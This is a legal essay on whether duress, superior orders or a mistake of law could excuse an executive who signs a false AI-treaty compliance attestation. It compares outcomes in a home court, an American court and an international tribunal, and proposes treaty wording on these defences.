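Secrecy laws create a different conflict, in which one government demands information that another forbids a company to give. From 2012 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pursued the Chinese affiliates of the four largest audit firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC) and a fifth firm. It wanted the auditors' working papers for its investigations of possible fraud at Chinese companies listed in the United States. The firms replied that Chinese secrecy law and direct instructions from China's securities regulator prevented them from sending the papers abroad, an act for which their staff could go to prison.

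In January 2014 an SEC administrative judge, Cameron Elliot, ruled against the five audit firms. He held that their refusal was wilful because they knew about the demand and chose not to comply, and that wilfulness did not require bad faith. He had little sympathy for them because they had registered to audit companies for American investors while knowing that they might be unable to answer an American regulator, which he called "gall". He barred the four large affiliates from auditing American-listed companies for six months and reprimanded the fifth firm.

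The ban never took effect. The firms appealed, China began to pass papers to the SEC through its own regulator, and in February 2015 the four affiliates settled for $500,000 each. Elliot's reasoning resembles prior fault in the law of duress, because the firms had accepted work likely to expose them to conflicting demands from two governments. A prosecutor could make the same argument against an executive who agreed to sign attestations for foreign inspectors in a country whose secrecy laws forbade honest attestations.

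Courts have been more lenient in other cases. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss holding company with old links to IG Farben sued to recover property that the United States had seized during the war. The trial judge dismissed the claim because the company had not produced bank records, which Swiss law made it a crime to produce. The Supreme Court restored the claim, calling the fear of prosecution "a weighty excuse", even when the threat comes from a foreign state. The Court noted that the company had tried hard to get permission and that nobody had found that it colluded with the Swiss authorities to block the records.

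Courts do not always excuse a company because foreign law forbids it to disclose information. In 2019 the appeals court in Washington upheld fines of $50,000 a day against Chinese banks that refused to produce records about North Korean transactions, although the banks said that Chinese law forbade it. Judges weigh how much the information matters, whether it is available elsewhere, how serious the foreign penalty is and how hard the company has tried to comply.

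### Why a lie is harder to excuse than silence

In all these secrecy cases the company openly said it was withholding something. The judge knew that papers were missing, could ask for them through the other government and could draw conclusions from their absence. The Supreme Court expressly left that last possibility open in *Rogers*, so the Swiss company could still have lost its claim for lack of evidence. A company that forges the papers gives the judge no reason to look further. The excuse for withholding papers therefore does not naturally cover forging them, and no American court seems to have accepted that it does.

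American judges have gone little further in excusing people who lied for their own government. The reversal of North's conviction on Count 9, which covered altering as well as destroying documents, meant only that the jury should have heard more evidence about what he believed. The jury's acquittals on the earlier lies to Congress come closest to excusing a lie told on orders, but they set no precedent, and the jurors may have had other doubts. The 1971 English ruling that allowed duress as a defence to perjury concerned a gang's threats of violence, not a decree or a ministry's instruction.

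The difference also affects what a signer could reasonably have done. A secrecy law usually forbids disclosure, and a person can obey it by writing "I am not permitted to answer." If a treaty treats silence as a sign of cheating, the government may need her to lie as well as keep the secret, but a court would ask whether the signer herself was ever in danger. If she can point only to a secrecy law, she has not shown that anyone compelled her to lie.

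Even if a decree did require the false figure, the executive would have trouble meeting the condition about territory, because she signs the attestation at home but it deceives inspectors abroad. She would also need evidence of the command. The Chinese ministry told an American court that it had ordered the price-fixing, since it regarded the policy as legitimate. A government that was secretly breaking a treaty could not confirm its order without admitting the breach. If it did admit it, the court would compare that statement with the government's earlier assurances of compliance, just as the trial judge compared the ministry's brief with what China had told the World Trade Organization. She would have a better chance if the government fell and its successor opened files that contained the decree.

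## How would the pleas fare for an AI executive in four situations?

An executive who signed a false attestation would have a strong defence if officials had threatened to hurt her family within hours, and almost none if they had threatened only her job or her company. The outcome would be harder to predict if they had threatened to detain her or assured her that a secret programme was legal. Governments already use some of the milder kinds of pressure on AI companies.

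### How governments press AI companies now

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause their release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). When that failed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls. His letter of 12 June required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States, could use the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

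The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A criminal violation of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. *Penalties*, a page from BIS, the bureau that enforces the controls, lists civil fines of $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a ban on exporting.

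These are heavy penalties for disobeying an order whose legal basis was doubtful. Between 2009 and 2014, the same bureau published three opinions that remote access to software is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that one of Anthropic's customers sued to have the order set aside. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government lifted the order within three weeks, after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included detecting and addressing security risks.

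In his letter, Lutnick told Anthropic to restrict a service, not to lie about one, and the company publicly explained what had happened. But *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) points out that the government did not publish the letter. If an official ever used a similar letter to tell an executive what to put in an attestation, her copy might be the only one a foreign court could see.

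China has put pressure on individuals by limiting their travel. In March 2026 officials summoned two founders of the AI company Manus from Singapore to Beijing, questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules, and told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The American company Meta had bought Manus for $2 billion. By May, researchers, founders and executives doing important AI work at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek reportedly needed approval to go abroad (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). By September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips, according to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting published by the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk.

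Neither Nusca nor 黃 specifies a penalty for travelling without approval. A regulation in force since 15 September 2026 lets Chinese ministries impose exit bans on citizens who have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Song and Guan (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, explain that these bans have no fixed length and that a person's job or employer is not enough to justify one. The authorities must normally give written reasons, except in matters of national security or criminal investigation. In *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (AFP, 2026), Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, says that security and criminal activities "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted".

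Several countries also require companies to help their intelligence services. The *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support intelligence work. Obstructing that work can lead to dismissal, a warning or up to 15 days' detention, or to prosecution if the obstruction is a crime. Under the *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (English text from China Daily, 2023), obstructing security officers can lead to ten days' detention and a fine of 30,000 yuan, and the officers can recommend that regulators revoke a company's licence. In Britain, a telecommunications company or executive who knowingly fails to help carry out an interception warrant can be fined, and an individual can be imprisoned for up to two years (*Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, GUARDINT, 2016).

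On paper, an executive risks more by refusing in Washington or London than in Beijing. But a court hearing a plea of duress has to consider what would really have happened to her if she had refused, and 15 days' detention could be the start of a much longer criminal investigation. None of these provisions expressly requires anyone to make a false statement. The Chinese intelligence law also forbids the agencies to exceed their powers, so a prosecutor could argue that it never obliged her to lie.

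### One attestation, three courts

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 computing operations, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A company secretly spends 8 million chip-hours on one run. If each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a realistic rate for an Nvidia H100, the total is 8,000,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14, or about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is about twelve times the limit. The executive has seen the logs but signs a statement that no run exceeded the limit that quarter.

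Assume that every court below has jurisdiction, that she has no immunity, and that the treaty contains no rule on defences. Prosecutors charge her with knowingly signing a false attestation in one of three courts:

- a court in her own country after a change of government, which applies a criminal code like Germany's;
- an American federal court, which applies section 1001, the false-statement law, because the attestation was addressed to the United States among other members;
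- an imagined tribunal, whose founders made false attestation a crime and copied the Rome Statute's rules on orders, mistakes and duress.

The prosecution can prove that the statement was false and that she knew it. The grid shows the likely verdicts. "Settled" means the existing rule gives a fairly clear answer, although no court has applied it to an AI attestation. "Guess" means judges or jurors would have to decide something the rule leaves open.

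| Pressure | Home court | American court | Tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Officials say the secret programme is lawful | Guilty, perhaps with a lower sentence (guess) | Not guilty if jurors accept that she thought signing was legal (guess) | Guilty (settled) |
| B. They threaten dismissal and loss of the company's licence | Guilty, probably with a lower sentence (guess) | Guilty (settled) | Guilty (settled) |
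| C. They threaten detention and take her passport | Could go either way (guess) | Guilty, unless detention meant a risk of serious injury (settled) | Guilty, unless detention meant a risk of serious injury (settled) |
| D. They threaten violence to her family within hours | Not guilty (settled) | Not guilty, if she can prove the threat (settled) | Not guilty, if judges accept that she intended no greater harm (guess) |

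### Case A: an assurance that the programme is lawful

Nobody threatens the executive, so she cannot plead duress in any of the three courts. She has to rely on what the officials told her, which was only that the programme was lawful. Lying about a secret programme can be unlawful even if the programme itself is lawful. Her position would be better if the officials had also told her that she could lawfully sign.

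The home court would treat her belief as a mistake of law, which excuses her under a German-style code only if she could not have avoided the mistake. German courts are fairly sympathetic to people who relied on the authority responsible for the matter and had no reason to doubt its advice. A written assurance from the treaty ministry might be enough, but a remark by a security officer would not. The prosecution would argue that being asked to sign a figure she knew was false gave her reason to doubt the advice.

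She would be safer in her own country's courts if the old government had passed a law permitting the false figure. Courts are reluctant to punish people for what was legal when they did it. After reunification, German courts convicted East German border guards who had shot people trying to escape, although East German law had appeared to allow the shooting. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld such convictions in 1996 because the killings were an extreme injustice. Falsifying a figure for a training run is far less serious, so that exception would probably not apply to her.

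A British provision shows how such a law might work. A minister can give a telecommunications operator a national security notice, and under section 252(8) of the Investigatory Powers Act, anything the notice requires is "lawful for all purposes" (GUARDINT). If the executive's country had a similar law and a notice expressly required the false figure, its courts might have to acquit her. An American court or an international tribunal would not have to follow that law.

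She has a better chance in the American court, where prosecutors must prove she knew that lying was unlawful. Under the ruling on Oliver North's destruction of documents, jurors could acquit her if they thought she had sincerely trusted the officials, even if her trust was unreasonable. But they may find it hard to believe that the head of a large company thought she could lawfully deceive inspectors.

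The tribunal would convict her. Its rule on orders applies only if the defendant was given an order and had a legal duty to obey it, and the officials gave her only an assurance. The offence requires knowledge that the statement was false. Her mistake about the law would help only if it meant she lacked that knowledge, but she knew the statement was false.

### Case B: the job and the licence

The plea of duress fails at the tribunal and in the American court because the threatened harm is neither death nor serious injury, so the judges need not ask whether she had another way out.

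The home court would have slightly more to consider, because a German-style code can sometimes justify an act that protects property. The executive could argue that losing the licence would have destroyed a company with thousands of employees. A judge would almost certainly reject this, because otherwise any government could free its signers from liability by threatening to revoke a licence.

Anthropic's experience also gives a court some reason to doubt that a threat to a company's business leaves an executive no choice. The company lost two products for less than three weeks, negotiated, and got them back. A firm with a single product, or one whose government does not negotiate, might be ruined. Ruin could justify a lower sentence, especially if she had nothing to gain from the lie.

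She might also plead foreign sovereign compulsion in the American court, since losing a licence is the kind of severe sanction the doctrine covers. But she would face the usual objections about territory and proof of the command.

### Case C: detention and the passport

Losing a passport does not amount to duress in any of the three courts, but it helps the executive prove that she could not have escaped by leaving the country.

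The threat of detention is the hardest situation for the home court to decide. A danger to her freedom can excuse her, but normally not if the detention would have been lawful, and the officials will have cited a security law. The judges would have to decide whether a ban on obstructing intelligence work covers someone who refuses to lie to a treaty body. The new government's judges may well decide it doesn't. They would then ask whether she could reasonably have been expected to endure the detention. A court might expect that of someone facing 15 days in a decent cell, but hardly of someone facing several years.

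In the American court and at the tribunal, she would need evidence that guards beat prisoners, or that they would withhold medicine she needed to survive. The prosecution might reply that the country's law forbids such treatment. China's counterespionage law, for example, provides for punishing officers who torture or unlawfully detain people. She could answer with records of how earlier detainees were treated. At the tribunal, she would also have to show that the injury would probably come soon after her arrest.

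### Case D: violence within hours

If officials threaten to seriously injure the executive's son that evening, she can meet most of the requirements in all three courts. The harm is serious, a few hours is soon enough even for strict judges, and threats to close family count. She must also have signed because of the threat, so the plea fails if she had already agreed to sign.

The prosecution would then look for a safe way out that she could have taken. She could not call the police if they worked for the people threatening her, and no foreign embassy could get her son to safety within hours. A US federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in 1984, when it ruled that a jury should have heard the duress plea of Juan Contento-Pachon, a Colombian taxi driver who swallowed balloons of cocaine and carried them to the United States. He said a trafficker had threatened to kill his wife and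 child, and that he had not gone to the police because he thought they were corrupt.

Proof may matter more than the legal tests. Officials rarely put such threats in writing and are unlikely to confirm them in court. To accept her defence, an American jury would have to find that the threat was more likely real than not. At the tribunal, the prosecution would have to prove her guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The same evidence could therefore lead to a conviction in America and an acquittal at the tribunal.

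### If she proposed the lie or knew the risk

If the executive suggested hiding the training run and the officials merely agreed, her plea fails in every case unless she later tried to withdraw. In case A, she can hardly claim that she relied on the government, because the idea was hers. In the other cases, she would have signed even without a threat, and the Nuremberg tribunals denied the compulsion defence to directors who had acted on their own initiative.

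The result is less clear if she proposed the lie in January, changed her mind in March, and signed only after the officials threatened her son. Although the threat made her sign, she had helped to create the danger, so the tribunal would probably deny her the defence. An American court might find that she had recklessly put herself in that position. The home court might be more lenient because she was protecting a child rather than herself. All three should count her attempt to withdraw in her favour at sentencing.

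Taking the post with knowledge of the risk defeats the plea less often. An executive who joins a leading Chinese AI company now can foresee that she and her family may need permission to travel, but that does not mean she accepted a risk that officials would attack her children. But if she knew that her predecessor had signed a false attestation after such a threat, and took the job without asking whether the practice had stopped, the tribunal would probably follow the Al Hassan majority and hold that she had willingly exposed herself to the danger. In case A, what she knew about the job would matter mainly as evidence that she had never believed the assurance.

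### If she signs again every quarter

Suppose security officers threaten the executive's brother in January, release him in February, and never mention him again. She signs false attestations in January, April, July and October. Each is a separate offence, so duress may excuse the January signature, but not the other three unless a threat still existed when she signed them.

She would probably argue that the threat never ended, because the officers could arrest her brother again at any time. Judges who followed the Al Hassan majority would reject this, but the home court might accept it as a continuing danger. Her case would be much stronger if an officer had asked after her brother shortly before each deadline, or if she had tried to stop signing and been warned.

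The January lie also makes it harder to tell the truth in April, because an honest second attestation could expose the false first one. Fear of prosecution for the January signature is not duress. She might have a duress plea if she feared that the officers would take revenge for the exposure, but she would need evidence that they were likely to.

A duty to correct earlier statements would make her position worse. The American export-control statute requires people who have certified facts to report immediately once they learn that a material fact has changed (govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*). If an AI treaty had a similar rule, she would be in continuing breach if she stayed silent after her brother was safe, even before the next attestation was due.

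The executive's return from a conference abroad between two signatures would count against her less if her husband and children needed government permission to leave the country, as the families of some Chinese executives reportedly do. She may have returned because of them, and a prosecutor would need to show that the whole family could have left safely.

### If she could have reported safely

A safe way to report will usually defeat the plea in case C if she had weeks before the deadline. In case A, it makes her mistake harder to believe, because she could have asked the treaty body whether the supposed exemption existed. In case D, it may make no difference to the first signature, because a confidential hotline cannot protect a child who is in danger that evening. Once the child is safe, she would be expected to use the hotline before signing again.

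The reporting channel has to be safe in practice. Chinese law gives people a right to report abuses by intelligence officers and bans retaliation for doing so, but the complaint goes to another part of the same state. A foreign court should ask whether anyone had made such a complaint without being harmed. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes that are not public and cover only a narrow set of violations, and they discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from their own governments. If a treaty body had such a programme, and other executives had used it without their government finding out, the executive would find it hard to explain why she had not.

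### How much harm does the lie do?

Some rules on duress require comparing the harm the accused caused with the harm she avoided. This is difficult with a false AI attestation because the lie may do no harm or may help cause a catastrophe, and the signer may not know which is more likely.

The invented run, for example, uses 1.2 × 10^25 operations, two to three times as many as the runs that produced DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues estimate those at about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24. Their developers published both models for anyone to download, so the defence could reasonably argue that a somewhat larger run was unlikely to endanger anybody. The prosecution could answer that training methods improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they set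 their limit low for that reason.

A court could try to multiply the possible harm by its probability, but the answer would depend almost entirely on the assumptions. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 percent. Suppose the hidden run accounted for one millionth of that risk. With 8 billion people alive, the expected deaths would be 0.1 × 0.000001 × 8 billion, or 800, and on that calculation the executive should have let her son die. If the run's share were one in a billion, the expected deaths would be 0.8 and she could save him, but no witness could tell the court which share was right.

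Judges would probably avoid this calculation, and the wording of the rules lets most of them do so. The Rome Statute denies the defence to a person who *intended* a greater harm than the one she sought to avoid. Under its definition, she intends a result if she means to cause it or knows that it will follow in the ordinary course of events, so a signer who sees a small chance of disaster and hopes it won't happen does not intend it. American federal courts compare the two harms when a defendant pleads necessity, but generally not when she pleads duress. A German-style code does not require a strict comparison either, but a judge could say that the signer should have accepted the danger to her family if she knew that her lie would put a great many people at risk.

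The comparison is more dangerous for her under a rule like Russia's, which requires that she caused less harm than she prevented. She passes easily if the model is never used, but may fail if it later helps someone kill thousands of people. That seems unfair, since she did the same thing for the same reason in both cases and could not have known the outcome when she signed.

A fairer test would depend on what she knew at the time. An executive who knew only that the run was twelve times over the limit had no strong reason to expect deaths. One who had read an internal evaluation showing that the model could design a dangerous virus, and knew that the government planned to release it, would be far more culpable. Executives could benefit under this test by avoiding their own company's evaluations. Courts can limit that problem by treating people who deliberately avoid the truth as if they knew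 it, as American courts often do.

The lie also does less damage if inspectors have other ways to find the run. Baker and colleagues describe their layers of verification as largely independent, so power meters or network monitors could still reveal the run despite a false signature. Without such devices, a false attestation could be the main reason nobody found the run.

### If the violation were a crime against humanity

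Suppose states widened the definition of crimes against humanity to cover the forbidden training run. Prosecutors would have to charge the executive with helping the people who carried it out, and would normally have to prove that she signed *for the purpose* of making the crime easier. An executive who signed to save her son could say she had no such purpose, and might be acquitted without needing to plead a defence. Prosecutors could avoid this problem by charging her with contributing to a group's crime, which can require only that she knew what the group intended.

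The new label would not change the verdict in case A as it stands, because an official assurance is not an order. It would matter if a binding decree had required her to sign and she had believed the decree was lawful. The tribunal could then acquit her of the lesser offence of false attestation under a rule like Article 33, but not of a crime against humanity, because Article 33 treats every order to commit one as manifestly unlawful.

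Threats to her job, her licence or her passport would still not amount to duress. The defence would remain available in case D, since the Rome Statute allows it for every crime in the court's jurisdiction. But the prosecution could argue more strongly that she intended the greater harm, because it would already have proved that she knew about a crime against a civilian population. If the American court treated her as an accomplice to murder, it would be unlikely to excuse her, because American law traditionally does not accept duress as a defence to murder.

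## Should a treaty rule these defences out, and in what words?

An AI treaty should probably rule out the defence of superior orders, as two human rights treaties already do, but keep a narrow defence of duress. Officials would then know in advance that a minister's written order will not protect them abroad. Ruling out duress as well would mostly punish people who signed false compliance reports because somebody threatened violence, and most of them would have signed whatever the treaty said.

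Drafters would have to write the exclusion into the treaty, because most treaties that create crimes do not contain one. The Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on chemical and biological weapons, compared seven such treaties, on crimes including hijacking, hostage-taking and the theft of nuclear material. Its *Commentary to the Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment* notes that only the Convention against Torture rules out superior orders as a defence. Under the other six, each country's courts apply their own rule.

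### Clauses that already bar the plea of orders

Article 2(3) of the 1984 Convention against Torture bars anyone from relying on an order from a superior or from the authorities "as a justification of torture". Article 6(2) of the 2006 Convention on Enforced Disappearance similarly provides that no order or instruction from any public authority "may be invoked to justify" the offence, in which a state secretly detains people and then denies holding them.

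Neither article mentions duress. Both concern justification, whereas a person who pleads duress normally asks for an excuse, so the wording does not rule out the plea. A prosecutor could reply that both conventions also reject "exceptional circumstances" as a justification. But the examples the conventions list are war, political instability and public emergencies, not a threat to the accused's family.

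The disappearance convention has two more provisions that an AI treaty could copy. Article 23 requires states to guarantee that they will not punish anyone who refuses an order to make a person disappear. Article 7 lets them reduce the sentence of a participant who helps to bring the victim back alive or to identify the culprits. An AI treaty could protect an official who refuses to sign a false declaration, and allow a lighter sentence for one who signed it but later exposed the hidden training run.

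The International Law Commission completed draft articles on crimes against humanity in 2019. Under draft Article 6(4), the fact that somebody committed such a crime on the order of a government or a superior "is not a ground for excluding criminal responsibility of a subordinate". This is wider than the wording of the two conventions because it covers excuses as well as justifications. But it concerns only the order, so if a threat came with the order, national law would decide whether the threat excused the accused.

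These draft articles are not yet a treaty. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly decided to hold a negotiating conference in 2028 and 2029, with preparatory meetings in 2026 and 2027. *Scope, General Obligations, and Obligation of Prevention*, published in November 2025 by a study group of the American Branch of the International Law Association (ABILA), proposes new wording for three of the early articles, but not for the article on orders.

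### The Harvard Sussex draft

The closest model for a treaty against false attestations is probably a draft on biological and chemical weapons that the Harvard Sussex Program began in 1996. The program's directors, Matthew Meselson and Julian Perry Robinson, point out in *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2003) that individual officials, suppliers and scientists make these weapons, while the existing conventions are mainly about states. Under those conventions, a country need not prosecute a foreigner on its territory who helped to make biological weapons in their own country.

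Article I of the *Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Developing* makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use biological or chemical weapons. It also covers building a factory for them, threatening to use them, ordering such work, or assisting it "in any way". The article does not list false declarations, but a chemist who knowingly signed one to hide a nerve gas plant would probably be guilty of assisting. A member country that found him on its territory would have to extradite him or send the case to its own prosecutors.

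Article II(3) of the draft rules out three defences: that the accused acted in an official capacity, on a superior's orders or instructions, or "otherwise in accordance with internal law". Excluding the third would matter a great deal to an AI executive, because it would defeat a plea based on a decree that required the false figure, even if the decree was valid under domestic law. The draft has no rule on duress, so each country would apply its own. Countries would also decide how far to reduce a sentence, according to the Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (1998).

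The draft does protect people who reasonably believed that the convention did not prohibit what they were doing. At a meeting of lawyers and officials in Cambridge in 1998, one participant objected that this conflicted with the bar on superior orders as a defence, according to the notes, *Workshop on International Criminalization of Biological and Chemical Weapons* (1998). Another saw no conflict, because an order could help the accused only if the existing weapons conventions allowed the work. According to the later commentary, an order alone does not make a belief reasonable, but the defence should protect soldiers and other subordinates who did not know what they were involved in.

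That compromise is too loose for false attestations. A signer who knows the figure is false could still argue that she reasonably believed she was allowed to sign, because the ministry had told her a confidential annex permitted it. An AI treaty could close this gap by accepting such a belief as a defence only if the treaty body had confirmed the exemption. This would be hard on an honest executive deceived by her government, but she could have checked with the treaty body, which is independent of that government.

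No group of states ever sponsored the draft. The Netherlands presented it to a European Union working group in January 2002, and the delegations agreed to send it to their governments. In April the British government listed the idea among eleven possible measures against biological weapons, and in November it said it was ready to see the draft taken forward. Meselson and Robinson thought the UN's legal committee might agree on a text within a year if several states introduced a resolution. The commentary, which gives membership figures from April 2008, still describes that resolution as a future step.

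The reasons are less well documented. Some participants in Cambridge worried that states without nuclear weapons might resent a treaty that criminalised makers of chemical weapons but not makers of nuclear ones. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every country to outlaw work on these weapons by non-state actors. That probably made another treaty seem less urgent, although the resolution did not cover officials working for their own governments. Governments may also have disliked the idea of foreign courts trying their officials, and they would have the same worry about an AI treaty.

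### The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention

Lawyers, scientists and disarmament experts wrote a model treaty to abolish nuclear weapons, which Costa Rica submitted to the United Nations in 1997. Costa Rica and Malaysia submitted an updated version ten years later, which appears in the United Nations' *Letter dated 17 December 2007 from the Permanent Representatives* (2008).

The model makes individuals criminally responsible for developing, testing, producing, keeping, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and for assisting any prohibited activity "in any way". They are responsible "regardless of their position", so a minister cannot use his office as a defence, but this wording does not settle whether a subordinate can use the minister's order as one. The articles on crimes and trials contain no rule on orders or duress.

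They do contain detailed rules on reporting. Everyone must report violations to the treaty's agency, and this duty overrides national security laws and employment contracts. An executive under a similar AI treaty could not easily plead that a secrecy law required her to keep quiet. The agency may also exempt a person from punishment if he voluntarily admits a violation before it hears about it from someone else. In deciding, it considers how serious the violation was and whether the admission came early enough to prevent or reverse the consequences.

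The model was written as a discussion document to show that nuclear disarmament was feasible, and its drafters did not expect states to adopt it as it stood. Costa Rica and Malaysia put it forward again in Geneva, in the United Nations' *Model Nuclear Weapons Convention* (2013). But a treaty of this kind needs the nuclear-armed states, and Weiss, in *Taking the Law Seriously*, notes that the United States opposed it. In 2017, 122 states adopted a much shorter ban on nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. It requires members to take measures against individuals, including criminal penalties, but has no rule on superior orders.

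### Four ways to write the rule

Suppose an AI treaty makes it a crime to knowingly sign a false attestation. The drafters could bar orders and keep duress, with a clause like this:

> 1. An order from a government or a superior, or a requirement of national law, does not excuse a person who knowingly signs a false attestation.
> 2. A person is not criminally responsible if they signed because of a threat of death or serious injury to themselves or another person, a reasonable person in their position would have believed the threat, and they had no safe way to avoid it. The harm need not be immediate.
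> 3. Paragraph 2 does not protect a person who helped to plan the violation.

The second paragraph sets one standard for all members' courts, which otherwise differ on how imminent the threatened harm must be. Drafters who wanted to protect a signer threatened with years in prison could add "prolonged detention". The third paragraph is a simple version of the rule on prior fault.

A stricter treaty could bar both defences and forbid judges to reduce a sentence because of either. The Nuremberg Charter applied both rules to a defendant's official position. No major treaty on international crimes seems to go this far with duress.

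A treaty could also allow duress only if the signer retracts the attestation or reports the threat once it is safe. The first paragraph above would stay, followed by:

> 2. A person who signed under duress is not criminally responsible if they retract the attestation, or report the threat to the treaty body, within 30 days of being able to do so safely.
> 3. The 30 days do not begin while a report would expose the signer, or anyone else the threat concerned, to death or serious injury.
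> 4. Prosecutors may not use the report as evidence against the person who made it, unless that person knew it was false.

Without the last paragraph, a signer who reported would be confessing to a crime and hoping that judges believed they had been threatened. Oliver North's case shows that the protection this paragraph promises can undermine a later trial. The risk is smaller here because prosecutors would usually have the signed attestation and the chip logs as well as the report. The clause is also more generous than the nuclear model, under which the agency can refuse an exemption and a signer cannot get one if inspectors find the violation first.

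Finally, the treaty could treat orders and duress only as mitigation. The International Law Commission's *Draft Code of Crimes against the Peace and Security of Mankind* (1996) does this for orders. The Commission explains that judges should not reduce the sentence automatically. Someone who obeyed out of fear for himself or his family may deserve a reduction, but a willing participant does not. Judges should weigh the harm from obeying against the probable harm from refusing. The code let courts consider duress as a full defence, so an AI treaty that allowed it only as mitigation would be stricter.

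Suppose the security service is holding the compliance chief's brother. The officers say the brother will die within the week, and the chief signs on 30 March. They release the brother in April, and by 1 May both men are safe in another member country. A prosecutor brings charges four years later, and the judges believe that the threat was real and that the chief had no safe way to avoid it.

| Treaty rule | He reports on 10 May | He never reports |
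|---|---|---|
| Bar orders, keep duress | Not guilty | Not guilty, but silence would normally make the threat harder to prove |
| Bar both | Guilty, though his help to investigators may lower the sentence | Guilty, with no reduction for the threat |
| Duress only if he reports | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Mitigation only | Guilty, probably with a very low sentence | Guilty, with a lower sentence |

A deputy minister who signed on her minister's instructions, without any threat, would be guilty under all four rules.

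The rule that depends on reporting is awkward because, if the chief never reports, the court convicts him of signing on 30 March for what he failed to do in May. He had no more choice in March than a man who later reported. It would be neater to keep duress as a defence to signing and create a separate, lesser offence of failing to correct a false attestation once it is safe, so that the chief is liable only for his silence.

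### Would people refuse earlier?

An executive who knows that foreign courts will not accept an order as a defence has a reason to refuse when officials first ask, before anyone threatens her. She can also tell the minister that no letter from him will help her abroad. Her government can pardon her or promise not to prosecute her, but it cannot bind a foreign court and may be unable to bind its successor.

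Colangelo (2017) makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons in *The Duty to Disobey Illegal Nuclear Strike Orders*, deriving a legal duty to disobey such orders from the law's refusal to accept orders as a defence. The International Law Commission argued in 1996 that subordinates play an indispensable part in international crimes, and that the law could not deter them if it never held them responsible. The Commission's reasoning applies well to false attestations, because the government needs a believable signer.

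The argument is much weaker for threats. Suppose the executive thinks there is a one in ten chance that a foreign court will eventually send her to prison for five years. That is an average of six months in prison, which might well outweigh a bonus or an unpleasant meeting with the minister, but will not outweigh her son's life. Neither would a sentence of twenty years, which raises the average to two years. The prospect of punishment can therefore counter milder pressure, but such pressure is already no defence under the usual rules on duress. Abolishing the defence would add deterrence mainly in cases of serious threats, where it is least likely to work.

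A better argument for abolition comes from a worry two of the judges in Erdemović's case had, that commanders could shield their subordinates from punishment by threatening them. Abolition would stop a government from shielding its signers in the same way. But threatened officials would still sign, and courts can deny the defence to people who helped plan the lie without abolishing it for everyone.

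Abolishing the defences might also deter careful people from becoming signers in a violent state, leaving the government to fill the posts with people who are loyal or reckless. Abolition would not make their attestations more credible either. Inspectors would know that a threatened person will probably sign under any rule, so they would have to discount signatures from that country anyway.

The evidence on deterrence is indirect. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Prosecution abroad is uncertain and often slow. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman mentioned in the Harvard Sussex commentary, sold Iraq chemicals for its chemical weapons in the 1980s. A Dutch court did not convict him until 2005. An executive who expects a similar delay may give the treaty little thought when a minister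 is waiting for her to sign a false declaration.

Some evidence suggests that international courts influence governments. Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons found in 2016 that governments that had joined the International Criminal Court tended to kill fewer civilians. But those governments may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure, and the study did not examine frightened subordinates. Nobody appears to have measured whether the Torture Convention's clause on orders has made anyone refuse to torture.

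The studies of Germans who refused to take part in massacres give more support to a strict rule, because they suggest that people can overestimate the danger of refusing. A rule that encouraged people to refuse once and see what happened might prevent some crimes. But this justifies requiring good evidence of a threat, not convicting someone who really faced one.

### Is it fair, and would it keep people silent?

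The compliance chief could have obeyed the treaty only by letting his brother die. Many people would admire a man who did that, but a criminal court should not punish everyone who fails to do so. Treating duress as mitigation reduces the unfairness, since judges could choose not to imprison him, but he would still have a conviction, which could end his career.

A conviction could also undermine the treaty's offer of asylum to whistleblowers. The 1951 Refugee Convention excludes people from refugee status if there are serious reasons to think they committed a serious non-political crime before they arrived. If an AI treaty made false attestation a serious crime and abolished the defence of duress, someone who signed a false attestation might have a weaker claim to that asylum.

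The practical objection seems to me at least as strong as the moral one. A signer who has no defence has a strong reason to help the government hide the lie. One participant in the Cambridge meeting made this point about technical workers in weapons programmes and suggested offering them amnesty if they testified for the prosecution. Without an amnesty, a treaty could lose informants like the Soviet biologist Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed much about a huge secret biological weapons programme. He had directed one of its institutes, so such a treaty would have given him a reason not to defect.

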